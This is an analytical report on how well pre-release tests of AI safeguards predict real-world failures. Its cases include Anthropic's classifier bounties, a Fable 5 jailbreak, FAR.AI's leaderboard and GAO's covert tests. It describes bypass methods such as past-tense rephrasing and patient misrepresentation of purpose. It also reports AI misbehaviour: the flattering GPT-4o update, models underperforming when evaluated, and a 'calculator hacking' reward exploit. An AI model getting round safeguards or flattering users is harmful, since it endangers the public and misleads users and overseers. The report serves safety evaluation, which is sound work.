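# Predicting real-world safeguard performance from pre-deployment test results

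## What safeguard tests measure and what counts as a gap

A safeguard is a measure meant to stop an AI model from causing harm. Developers of large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, train the models to decline dangerous requests, add filters and monitor how customers use them. They test these safeguards before a release and use the results to help argue that the release is safe. After the release, millions of people use the model, some of them try to break its safeguards, and the developer finds out how well the tests predicted the safeguards' performance.

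A safeguard's pre-deployment test results are hard to compare with its real-world performance. Two developers can both report that a safeguard "failed 1% of the time" when they have measured almost entirely different things.

### One request, from prompt to reply

Suppose a user asks a commercial chatbot for help growing a dangerous pathogen. The developer's access rules first determine which version of the system the user gets. Most people get the fully filtered version, but a few vetted customers do not. For example, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) mentions a life-sciences company that can use up to 10,000 exemptions from the filters against chemical and biological weapons.

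For everyone else, the prompt first goes to an input classifier, a separate model that labels text as harmful or harmless and can block it. If the classifier lets the prompt through, it goes to the main model, which has been trained to refuse harmful requests. If the model complies anyway, an output classifier checks its reply. Some replies look harmless unless they are read with the prompt, so Anthropic built a classifier that reads both together. In human red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a safeguard fail), this cut successful jailbreaks, meaning prompts that get past the safeguards, by more than half. It also increased compute use by 50%. To reduce the extra compute, Anthropic added a lightweight classifier that screens every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier that uses more compute.

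If all of these defences fail, the user receives the reply. An offline monitor may still flag the conversation afterwards, and staff can then ban the account or patch the weakness. Offline monitors can be more powerful than real-time filters because no user is waiting for them, but Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that it had given this layer less emphasis because it found it too hard to act on. Slower measures, such as bounties for people who report jailbreaks, help protect the system as a whole. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, a guide from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), groups measures that keep the defences effective over time as "maintenance safeguards". It lists them alongside access safeguards (who can use the system) and system safeguards (what the system will do for them).

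Each safeguard layer has its own failure rate, which is different from the failure rate of the whole system. If refusal training fails on 10% of harmful requests and the classifiers miss 5% of harmful replies, then 0.5% of harmful requests get through, provided the two kinds of failure are independent. They may well not be, because an attacker may keep the prompts that beat both layers.

### The vocabulary of test results

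The two basic measures for classifiers and monitors are recall, the share of harmful cases the system flags, and the false positive rate, the share of harmless cases it flags by mistake. Both can differ between a single stage and the whole system. Suppose a system blocks an exchange only when a first classifier flags it and a second confirms the flag. If the first flags 5% of harmless exchanges and the second wrongly confirms 2% of those, the system blocks 0.1% of harmless exchanges. If each classifier catches 95% of the harmful exchanges it receives, the system blocks about 90% of all harmful exchanges.

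Attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that obtain the harmful result, as judged by a stated grader (a person or, more often, another model). Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that published rates usually count attack *goals* instead, and that a goal may count as reached if any one of many tries succeeds. In one comparison they examine, a method scored 0.89 using the best of 392 replies per request, while another scored 0.31 using a single reply. A request with a 1% chance of succeeding on one try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. When the researchers sent plain harmful requests 50 times each to Llama 2 7B Chat, an older open model, the success rate was 0.83 without any jailbreak.

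A universal jailbreak is a single technique that works across a wide range of forbidden requests. Testers worry about it more than about one-off tricks because a weapons project would need help with dozens of questions over weeks or months. Tests differ on how wide the range must be. In its May 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic used the phrase "highly effective universal jailbreaks" only for techniques that extract detailed and accurate answers to the majority of questions in a domain. The research nonprofit FAR.AI, in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), requires success on more than three quarters of a domain's harmful requests. A technique that works on 60% of requests could therefore meet Anthropic's definition but not FAR.AI's.

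These measurements feed into a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* sketches a safety case in which red-teamers estimate how much effort it takes to evade the safeguards, and a risk model uses that result to estimate how much real-world misuse the safeguards deter. An error in the test result therefore causes an error in the risk estimate.

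### Three questions behind one number

People read a single test result as the answer to any of three questions: how often the safeguard fails on ordinary traffic, how often it fails when someone attacks it, and how much effort the first serious bypass takes.

Measuring how often safeguards fail in ordinary traffic requires a representative sample of what users type. The result is a frequency, such as failures per 100,000 conversations. Most pre-release tests are unsuited to this because developers fill them with difficult or hostile prompts. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) treat stress-testing and estimating everyday frequency as separate tasks in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI study. They still want hostile prompts for stress-testing.

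Safeguard tests against an attacker measure an attack success rate, which is a property of the whole test set-up. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that a harm rate is not a property of the model alone, because it also depends on how the testers tried to elicit harm, how they scored replies, which attacker they had in mind and how they sampled. Changing any of these changes the rate, even if the model stays the same.

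Testers measure the effort an attacker needs in hours or dollars. AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, so a yes-or-no tally would not distinguish them, but the expert time needed to find one for biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. FAR.AI ran the same attacks on four models in 2026 and estimated that a universal jailbreak would cost $58 for the weakest. It found none for the two strongest and estimated that one would likely cost more than $14,000. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) covers more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming on Anthropic's newer classifiers and reports the rate at which red-teamers found vulnerabilities and the shortest time to the first one.

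A safeguard can do well on one of these questions and badly on another. A filter might miss only one in a thousand ordinary harmful messages, yet a patient expert might find a way around it within a week, after which anyone who has the expert's method gets through nearly every time. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "evaluation deception" for reading a narrow result as broad safety, whether or not anyone intends to deceive. OpenAI's safety framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), lists the kinds of evidence separately: red-team success relative to resources, the prevalence of jailbreaks in past deployments, and results from bounties and benchmarks. According to the same paper, OpenAI makes no explicit commitment to carry out these assessments.

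### The gap ratio

The gap ratio is the failure rate in use divided by the failure rate in the test, with failure defined and graded the same way in both. A classifier that misses 1% of harmful requests in testing and 5% in use has a gap ratio of 5. The same change sounds minor when stated as a drop in recall from 99% to 95%, although harmful requests get through five times as often. A ratio above 1 means the test overstated the safeguard's performance, and a ratio below 1 means the test understated it. Both failure rates should be reported with the ratio, because an increase from one failure in a million to five in a million also gives a ratio of 5.

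Williams and colleagues use a similar measure that always divides the larger rate by the smaller. This conveniently describes the typical size of an error, but the result is 5 whether the safeguard turned out five times worse or five times better, and that difference matters for a safety case.

The ratio is undefined when the test finds no failures. The OpenAI team handles this by adding half a failure to the count and one to the number of cases, so that zero failures in 520 prompts becomes roughly 0.1%. This keeps the ratio finite, but it also makes the ratio for a clean test grow with the size of the test. If the rate in use is 0.5%, a clean test of 520 prompts gives a gap ratio of about 5, while a clean test of 5,200 gives about 52, even though the larger test is better. Small tests are also a problem when they do find failures. One failure in 100 prompts is compatible, at 95% confidence,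 with a true rate anywhere from about 0.03% to 5.4%, so the 1% and the 5% in the example above could come from the same safeguard performing identically. A test with 100 failures in 10,000 prompts would rule out that explanation.

Effort has no failure rate, so the gap ratio does not apply to it. There one compares hours with hours or dollars with dollars.

### What makes the comparison valid

Safeguard tests and measurements of real-world use must define harm the same way. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten "harmful" prompts on political activities from a published test and found that complying with one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline, and two were clearly fine. A high failure rate on such prompts is weak evidence of harm in use, where the developer may count only clear violations.

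They must also share a grader, and the reason is a short formula. If the true failure rate is α, the grader's measured rate will on average be

measured rate = (true positive rate × α) + (false positive rate × (1 − α)).

The true positive rate here is the grader's own recall. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of two systems that both have a true failure rate of 50%. Using a grader that is 80% accurate on both can still produce measured failure rates of 46% for one and 60% for the other, because the grader makes different kinds of mistakes on their replies.

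Even if the same grader is used in testing and deployment and its error rates stay the same, comparing its results can mislead when the true failure rates are far apart. Suppose a grader catches 90% of real failures and wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies. In an attack test with a true failure rate of 20%, it reports 18.8%, which is close. On ordinary traffic with a true rate of 0.1%, it reports about 1.1%, eleven times too high, and nearly everything it flags is a mistake. Comparing rare failures in deployment with common ones in a test therefore requires correcting for the grader's errors first.

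Each rate also depends on whose requests it includes. The OpenAI study covers ChatGPT users who allow the company to use their data, and excludes business accounts, API use and conversations with attached files, so its rates apply only to the remaining conversations. A red team of specialists is a different population, and dividing the failure rate among ordinary users by the red team's success rate gives a number with no clear meaning.

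The system version matters because developers keep changing their safeguards. Anthropic reports that it changed its classifiers repeatedly after May 2025 to make them more robust and cheaper, and that it ran a dedicated bounty before significant changes. A failure in November may therefore involve a different safeguard from the one tested in May. Results also depend on the surrounding software and the form of the question. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that measured safety can differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points between test formats.

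### The "evaluation gap"

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts with nominees from over 30 countries, describes an "evaluation gap", a broader version of this problem in which pre-release test results do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the world. The report gives three reasons for the gap.

Many tests do not measure what they are supposed to. Multiple-choice questions let a model reach the right answer by shortcuts, and models sometimes underperform when they are being evaluated. A good score also does not guarantee that a system will behave well with real users. In one study, language models tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed close to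 those of more reliable models. Testers also cannot foresee every way a model might fail. Rephrasing a harmful request in the past tense was enough to get around some models' safety training.

The account is persuasive, but it is about AI testing in general, and much of its evidence concerns what models can do. Bengio and colleagues observe that tests often seem to overstate a system's practical usefulness. If tests also overstate dangerous abilities, the real danger is smaller than the results imply, but if they overstate how well a safeguard works, the danger is larger. Bengio and colleagues do not estimate the size of the gap for any given safeguard, and they list the thin evidence on how safeguards perform across real uses as a problem for policymakers.

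### Why public cases are a biased sample

The public record of jailbreaks and misuse, the obvious source of that evidence, is a poor sample because it mostly captures failures. Researchers publish them, journalists write about them, and Anthropic pays up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak, but people rarely report that a classifier blocked a request and the user gave up. The number of attempts is also usually missing, except in organised exercises such as Anthropic's public demo of its Constitutional Classifiers. Ten published bypasses could therefore come from a thousand attempts or ten million.

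While that makes safeguards look worse, other omissions make them look better than they are. The hackers in Anthropic's bounty programme sign non-disclosure agreements, so some known failures never become public. Other failures are unknown even to the developer. In February 2026, Anthropic knew of no publicly available universal jailbreak since it launched its upgraded classifiers the previous May. It had found none in private forums either, but said it could not tell whether none existed or its searchers had failed to get into the right places. In August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company disclosed a gap that was still open when it published its February report. It thought the gap very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, but changed its assessment of the February risk from "very low" to "low" and said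 other similar problems were now more likely.

Records of misuse have the same weakness because they include only the cases somebody caught. Anthropic's September 2026 threat intelligence report describes malicious use of Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models but none of Fable or Mythos, which have stronger cyber safeguards. The safeguards may have worked, fewer people may have tried to misuse those models, or those who succeeded may have been harder to detect.

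Measuring recall in use is difficult even for a developer with complete logs. To find the harmful conversations that the classifier missed, someone has to label a random sample of the traffic it let through. If one in 100,000 of those conversations is harmful, a sample of a million will contain about ten harmful ones.

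## Safeguards against misuse before and after release

Because missed requests are hard to count, the public evidence on deliberate misuse comes mostly from contests, outside audits and individual discoveries. The cases here date from 2025 and 2026. None gives a gap ratio, but several show whether an early test result pointed in the right direction.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Constitutional Classifiers are filters on a language model's inputs and outputs. Anthropic trains them on examples that a language model generates from a "constitution", a list of the kinds of content to allow and forbid.

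In February 2025 Anthropic published the results of its first large test. It had invited independent jailbreakers to attack a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, offering up to $15,000 to anyone who could use a single technique to get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. Over two months, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more, and none succeeded. The requirement was strict, since a technique that worked on nine of the questions would not have counted.

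The prototype refused too many harmless requests and used too much computing power to be practical. Anthropic revised it and tested the new version with 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts. The classifiers cut the share of prompts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. They also increased compute use by 23.7% and raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38%, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations. Anthropic called the revised system about as robust as the prototype, but it based that judgement on the machine-written prompts, while human testers had spent their 3,000 hours on the prototype.

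Anthropic then opened the revised system to the public from 3 to 10 February 2025 and challenged participants to get it to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got it to answer all eight in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and that a second was borderline, because the technique needed substantial changes from question to question. The other two also got detailed answers to all eight questions but did not meet the contest's criteria. The number of failures is therefore one, two or four, depending on the definition.

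The hours of effort do not support the conclusion that the safeguard held for 3,000 hours in testing but failed much faster, within a week, in public. Anthropic counted about 3,700 hours of effort in the demo. If discoveries come at random, a system that yields an average of one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours would survive 3,000 hours about 44% of the time.

The two totals also cover different groups. In the bounty programme, Anthropic counted participants who had sent at least 15 queries and run into the classifiers at least three times. In the demo, it counted the 339 people who had passed at least one question. Counting everyone in the demo gives 13,960 users and more than 10,000 hours, which makes the demo system look nearly three times as hard to break.

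The demo also tested a revised system and used eight questions on one topic, whereas the bounty had used ten. Participants learned from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough to count, which a real attacker could learn only by trying to follow the instructions. Anthropic also did not change the classifiers during the week, but on a live product it could investigate users who repeatedly trigger them and fix weaknesses as they appear. For these two reasons, the classifiers might perform better in real use than they did in the demo. However, Anthropic announced the demo's cash prizes only on the third day, so the strongest attackers may have started late.

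*Constitutional Classifiers++* reports further red-teaming of this design. Red-teamers sent 695,000 queries to a version that guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7 and found 13 "high-risk vulnerabilities", which the paper defines as attacks that get the model to answer more than five of eight questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Four of the 13 worked on all eight questions and took an average of 27 hours to find. This average isn't directly comparable to the 3,000 hours, because it covers only the time that successful red-teamers reported spending, while the 3,000 hours include the time of everyone who found nothing.

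The attacks exploited a weakness in how screening was divided between the input and output classifiers. Someone who gets past the classifiers this way also gets worse answers from the model. On a set of difficult science questions, one attack cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74.2% to 49%, and another cut it to 32.3%. The gap between the two results suggests that other attacks could reduce accuracy less.

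The replacement classifier, which reads prompt and reply together, had two high-risk vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries, or 0.009 per thousand, compared with 0.019 for the older design. This is only weak evidence of an improvement, because if the two systems were equally vulnerable, chance alone would produce a split this favourable about a quarter of the time. The only attack that worked on all eight questions took 100 hours to find, which also suggests an improvement.

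Testing of a later two-stage version, which used less compute, found five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries. No participant found a single technique that got the system to answer all eight questions in nearly as much detail as an unguarded model. But according to a footnote, expert red-teamers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the same system, using automated tools and substantial effort. The bounty result therefore overstated how well the safeguard would withstand stronger attackers.

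All of these results measure effort in organised tests, so they give no gap ratio and say little directly about malicious users.

### Claude Fable 5 and the Amazon report

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 together with Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model but fewer safeguards. Anthropic considered Mythos 5 better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts, so it gave access only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Fable 5 went on the market, so its safeguards had to keep everyone else from using those abilities.

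In the weeks before the launch, the US government, AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own teams attacked these safeguards for thousands of hours in total without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* adds that the tests showed the safeguards were substantially more effective than those of any earlier deployed model. At release, Anthropic had warned that narrow jailbreaks remained possible and that someone would probably find a universal one eventually.

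Two days after the launch, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon shared a report on how its researchers had got past the safeguards and reached parts of the model that pose a national security threat. On 12 June the government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

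Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the fullest account of what Amazon had found. The technique led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that demonstrated how to exploit one. Anthropic found the same vulnerabilities using Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, and every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

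The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. The classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. Because Anthropic trained it to stop this technique, the 99% figure does not estimate how well the safeguards will perform against new attacks.

### A failure or a finding inside the safety margin?

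This can reasonably be called a safeguard failure because Amazon's researchers got past the filters despite thousands of hours of earlier testing, and the government took the result seriously enough to act within a day.

Anthropic considers the Amazon technique a minor finding. It deliberately sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that only requests that look clearly safe get through. It made this "safety margin" larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. A jailbreak can therefore get past the classifier without reaching anything dangerous. Anthropic says the Amazon technique fell within this margin and describes what it unlocked as routine defensive work.

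The vulnerability-finding fits this description well. Defenders look for such flaws every day, and Anthropic lists finding flaws that other models can already find as a low-risk use, though it blocks much of this use out of caution. The exploit code fits less well. Anthropic lists exploit development as a high-risk use that it expects to block, and writes that it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. It published this list after the episode, so what the classifiers are meant to block may have changed in the meantime. Still, Anthropic's better argument for that one output is that weaker models could write the same code. That argument is about harm and leaves open whether the classifier worked as intended.

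Anthropic has the stronger case on harm. Anyone with access to the vulnerabilities and the other models could repeat its comparison, and if the comparison is right, an attacker gained nothing from Fable 5. It is still uncertain how much further the technique could have gone. Anthropic wrote that the technique exposed no abilities specific to Mythos, but even if the reported outputs were easy to get elsewhere, the technique might have been able to produce harder ones.

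The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, seems to have leaned towards Anthropic's view. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI's opinion of the old safeguards matters most here, but only Anthropic has reported it. The Miami Herald reported that CAISI tested and approved the new safeguards before the controls ended, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his side had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

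FAR.AI, an outside reviewer, found no universal jailbreaks in Fable 5 when it tested the restored model in July. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* is more pessimistic about the industry as a whole and notes that people have found universal jailbreaks even in the most advanced models.

Anthropic's pre-launch claim was about universal jailbreaks, and it still held at the end of June, when Anthropic knew of none. Anthropic had said to expect narrow techniques like Amazon's. Zero universal jailbreaks and one narrow success don't give a gap ratio, because they are not failure rates for the same event. Anthropic has also changed the system since June, adding the stricter cyber classifier and retraining the biology classifier to let through more harmless work.

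### Grading the severity of a jailbreak

Part of the trouble in June was that the government and Anthropic had no common measure of how severe a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since drafted one, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It runs from CJS-0 (findings of no practical concern) to CJS-4 (critical findings), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

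Assessors first score capability gain, meaning how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. If that score is zero, they stop and rate the finding CJS-0. Otherwise they add scores for how many distinct tasks the technique works on, how easy it is to turn into a working attack, and how easy it is to obtain. The sum sets a provisional level, which they can raise but not lower.

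If Anthropic is right about the other models, the Amazon finding gave an attacker no advantage and would start at CJS-0, though assessors could still raise that rating. An earlier standard might have prevented some confusion, but a government official might reasonably object that the company whose safeguards were in dispute led the drafting.

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw before any other tool could, that would have been a severe problem. The same behaviour today scores zero, because every scanner now detects the flaw.

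Grading the severity of a safeguard failure against the other tools available at the time makes sense for deciding how urgently to respond. It works less well for checking a forecast, since a safeguard could have fewer "severe" failures in use than in testing only because rival models had caught up in the meantime. A fair comparison would have to grade both sets of failures against the tools available on the same date.

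### FAR.AI's comparison of four models

FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) applies one test to several developers' models. The researchers assembled 67 jailbreak building blocks, mostly from public sources, and combined them into 1,000 random attacks and 500 that experts put together. In the week of 13 July 2026, they ran these against four flagship models in five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. They used only static attacks, which do not change in response to the model's replies.

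| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-guided attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

An attack counts in this table if it was universal in at least one of the five areas. When experts chose the combinations, the share of successful attacks rose from 6% to 77% on Grok and from 2% to 46% on Gemini. Experts mostly improved attacks on weak points that the random search had already found, since the two methods ranked these two models' weaknesses across the areas in nearly the same order. Zero successes in 1,000 random attacks is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate of about four per thousand, so FAR.AI gives only a minimum cost for the two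 strongest models.

Anthropic's pre-launch testing of Fable 5 and FAR.AI's testing both found zero failures, so their failure rates can't be compared as a ratio. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but FAR.AI's fixed attacks were an easier test than the thousands of hours of human red-teaming that came before, and by July Fable 5 also had its new cyber classifier.

The other developers' statements are harder to check. The Next Web reported that OpenAI had rated its GPT-5.6 models "High" for biological and chemical risk and had deployed additional safeguards. That rating concerns what the models can do, so it doesn't predict how many jailbreaks FAR.AI would find. *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026) quotes replies to a government audit from Google and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok. Google wrote that it continues to improve its models,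 and SpaceXAI wrote that it works to improve safety with each release.

According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, AI companies have usually described a model's safeguards by comparing them with those of the previous version. Timm and colleagues tested both Grok 4.5 and the older Grok 4.3, and their results show how little such a comparison can reveal. Their expert-guided attacks included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, so a developer that tested only biology could truthfully have announced a large improvement. In the other four areas, however, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more. FAR.AI put the cost of finding one in the cyber area at $24.

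FAR.AI treats its test as a minimum standard. The dollar figures apply to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit, and they measure how hard a jailbreak is to find, not its market price.

### The US government's covert tests

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates on behalf of Congress, tested the four most-used chatbot platforms, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, without telling the companies. Investigators randomly assigned each platform to one of two scenarios, in which they sought a plan for either a bomb attack meant to cause mass casualties or an attack on the electrical grid.

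All four platforms produced a plan in less than 12 hours. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), each platform's safeguards responded at some point, for example by refusing requests, removing information or suspending an account, but the investigators got past them with common techniques. The investigators checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, and judged them viable. GAO noted that the information was not new, but that the chatbots had assembled in hours what would otherwise take weeks or months. The plans also had mistakes. Mascaro reports that one had roads in the wrong places and another overlooked high walls that would have blocked the view of the targets.

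Brinsa (2026), in *AI Safety Can Be Lied To*, a commentary on the full report, writes that the investigators began with prewritten prompts from the standards agency NIST, the research organisation MITRE and academic studies, which failed on all four platforms. The investigators then improvised, writing each new message in response to the chatbot's last answer, and this worked on all four. They had planned to give up on a platform after 24 working hours, but each took less than half that time.

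Differences in method help reconcile GAO's results with FAR.AI's, which appear to conflict. In FAR.AI's study, Timm and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 and found no universal jailbreak for either, in explosives or any other area. Their attacks were static, like the prewritten prompts that failed for GAO. GAO also needed only one usable plan from each platform, whereas FAR.AI counts an attack only if it works on more than three quarters of the requests in an area. A model can therefore pass FAR.AI's test and still give a bomb plan to someone who lies to it patiently. GAO may also have tested earlier versions, since it worked in the spring and kept the model details confidential.

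Brinsa also cites OpenAI's reply, in which the company reported that three of the 325 ChatGPT responses it reviewed fell short of its current policy. That is a failure rate of 0.9% per response, yet GAO got a plan it considered viable from its only ChatGPT test. Both results can be correct, because a user can get a usable plan from a few bad answers in a conversation, or from several acceptable ones that are dangerous in combination. A developer that forecasts from the rate per response would badly underestimate how often a determined user succeeds.

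One company suspended the investigators' account, but only after the test had ended and they had their plan. Two other companies deleted parts of the chat history the day after testing, and GAO could not tell whether this was a safeguard or an error.

The companies disputed the finding's relevance more than its substance. Anthropic did not contest that a determined tester can obtain harmful content by misrepresenting a request's purpose, though it could not verify GAO's findings. Google noted that GAO had tested earlier models. All four companies told GAO they had since improved their models and safeguards, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026).

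GAO tested each of the four platforms once, succeeded every time, and did not disclose which platform produced which plan. This is good evidence that safeguards of that period could fail against users who looked ordinary and had plenty of time. But one success per platform is compatible with almost any failure rate, and without the platforms' names, nobody can match a plan to a developer's earlier test results.

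### Evidence from actual users

The attackers so far were all testers, but The Next Web describes a case with real users. Hundreds of people began asking ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons after OpenAI had upgraded it. Experts who read some of the conversations judged the information dangerously accurate, and OpenAI banned the accounts. By 2024, OpenAI's own testing had shown that extended questioning could get ChatGPT to give increasingly dangerous biological guidance. The internal testing therefore identified the right weakness, but the failure rate among real users can't be calculated because the number of refused requests is unknown.

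Grok's image generator failed more publicly in the winter of 2025 to 2026, when users had it make sexualised images of people. Calculating a gap ratio for this case would require a pre-release failure rate for the same kind of request from Grok's developer, xAI (now SpaceXAI). It would also require the number of such requests that Grok refused after release, because a count of the images gives only the failures.

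The table shows what each case offers for comparison.

| Case | Earlier result | Later result | Gap ratio? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Classifiers, prototype and public demo | No universal jailbreak in over 3,000 hours | One in about 3,700 hours | No. The system, questions and conditions changed, so the hours are only roughly comparable. |
| Two-stage classifiers | No bounty participant got near-full detail on all eight questions | Experts outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks | No. The test overstated the safeguard, but the experts' number of attempts is missing. |
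| Fable 5, universal jailbreaks | None in thousands of hours | None known to Anthropic by 30 June, and none in FAR.AI's July test | No. The earlier result held, with no failures on either side to divide. |
| Fable 5, narrow jailbreaks | Anthropic expected some | Amazon found one | No. A warning and a single success are not rates. |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 | General statements about risk and improvement | 0, 18 and 63 universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | No. The statements contain no failure rate. |
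| GAO's covert tests | Prewritten prompts failed on all four platforms | Improvised prompts succeeded on all four | No. GAO ran one test per platform and withheld the names. |
| ChatGPT and biological weapons | Internal tests found that extended questioning worked | Some users obtained dangerously accurate answers | No. The test identified the weakness, but the number of attempts is missing. |
| Grok's sexualised images | A matching pre-release failure rate would be needed | Users obtained the images | No. A count of images is not a failure rate. |

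## Trained behaviour, filters and monitors in everyday use

Safeguards also fail when nobody is trying to break them. Ordinary users talk to a model in ways its tests didn't cover, and filters and monitors process kinds of traffic that their developers never tested them on.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and the new version began to flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. Researchers call this tendency to please the user sycophancy. OpenAI's Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, discourages sycophancy, and earlier training had limited it. A trained safeguard therefore failed without any user attacking it.

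The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, usage data and user feedback had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before a conversation, and on Monday it started restoring the previous version. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week, according to OpenAI's first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

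OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks OpenAI ran before the release. Offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test prompts, covered maths, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. The results generally looked good, including those on behaviour. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gave a small number of users the new version and compared their ratings and usage with other users'. These users seemed to like the new version. The safety evaluations that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, plus some high-stakes topics such as suicide and health.

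Expert testers also chatted with the model. Some felt that its behaviour was slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but no pre-release evaluation that tracked sycophancy. It released the model because the quantitative results were favourable, despite the unease of a few testers. A week later it called this the wrong decision.

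The A/B test was a weak check because it counted users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI had also used to train the update. In reinforcement learning, a developer scores a model's replies and trains the model to produce more of the kind that score well. For this update, OpenAI had added a score based on those ratings. Its early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main score that had been restraining sycophancy. A model that had learned to win approval would get good ratings in the A/B test whether or not it had become more useful. Testing with ten times as many users would only have measured that approval more precisely.

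The episode has no gap ratio because OpenAI had no sycophancy rate from before the release. Having no test is different from having a test that found no failures. A test that found no sycophantic replies to five hundred prompts that invite flattery would have put an upper limit on the failure rate, which good scores in maths and coding could not do.

*Is ChatGPT actually fixed now*, an essay by someone whose team had built tests for AI misbehaviour, discusses whether a sycophancy test would have revealed the problem if OpenAI had run one. A poor test might have missed it, as the A/B test did. However, some of the expert testers noticed a change without looking for sycophancy, so a direct test would probably have had a fair chance of detecting it.

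OpenAI afterwards promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and to let behaviour problems block a launch, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions. These changes address the omission OpenAI knows about, but its alignment researchers acknowledge on the company's blog that some failures appear only when a model is exposed to the full range of real use. One example is "calculator hacking", in which a model used its web browser as a calculator. Their remedy is to have a model read real conversations and look for subtle signs that the user was badly served. Flattery is hard to detect this way because many people enjoy it.

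### Safeguards that weaken as a conversation grows

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (26 August 2025) acknowledges that the company's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges than in long ones, and that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as the conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions intent, but give an answer that goes against its safeguards after many more messages. The statement came as a wrongful-death lawsuit was making headlines. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Admits Safety Controls ‘Degrade,’ As Wrongful Death Lawsuit Grabs Headlines*, Maria and Matt Raine of California say that ChatGPT assisted in the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam.

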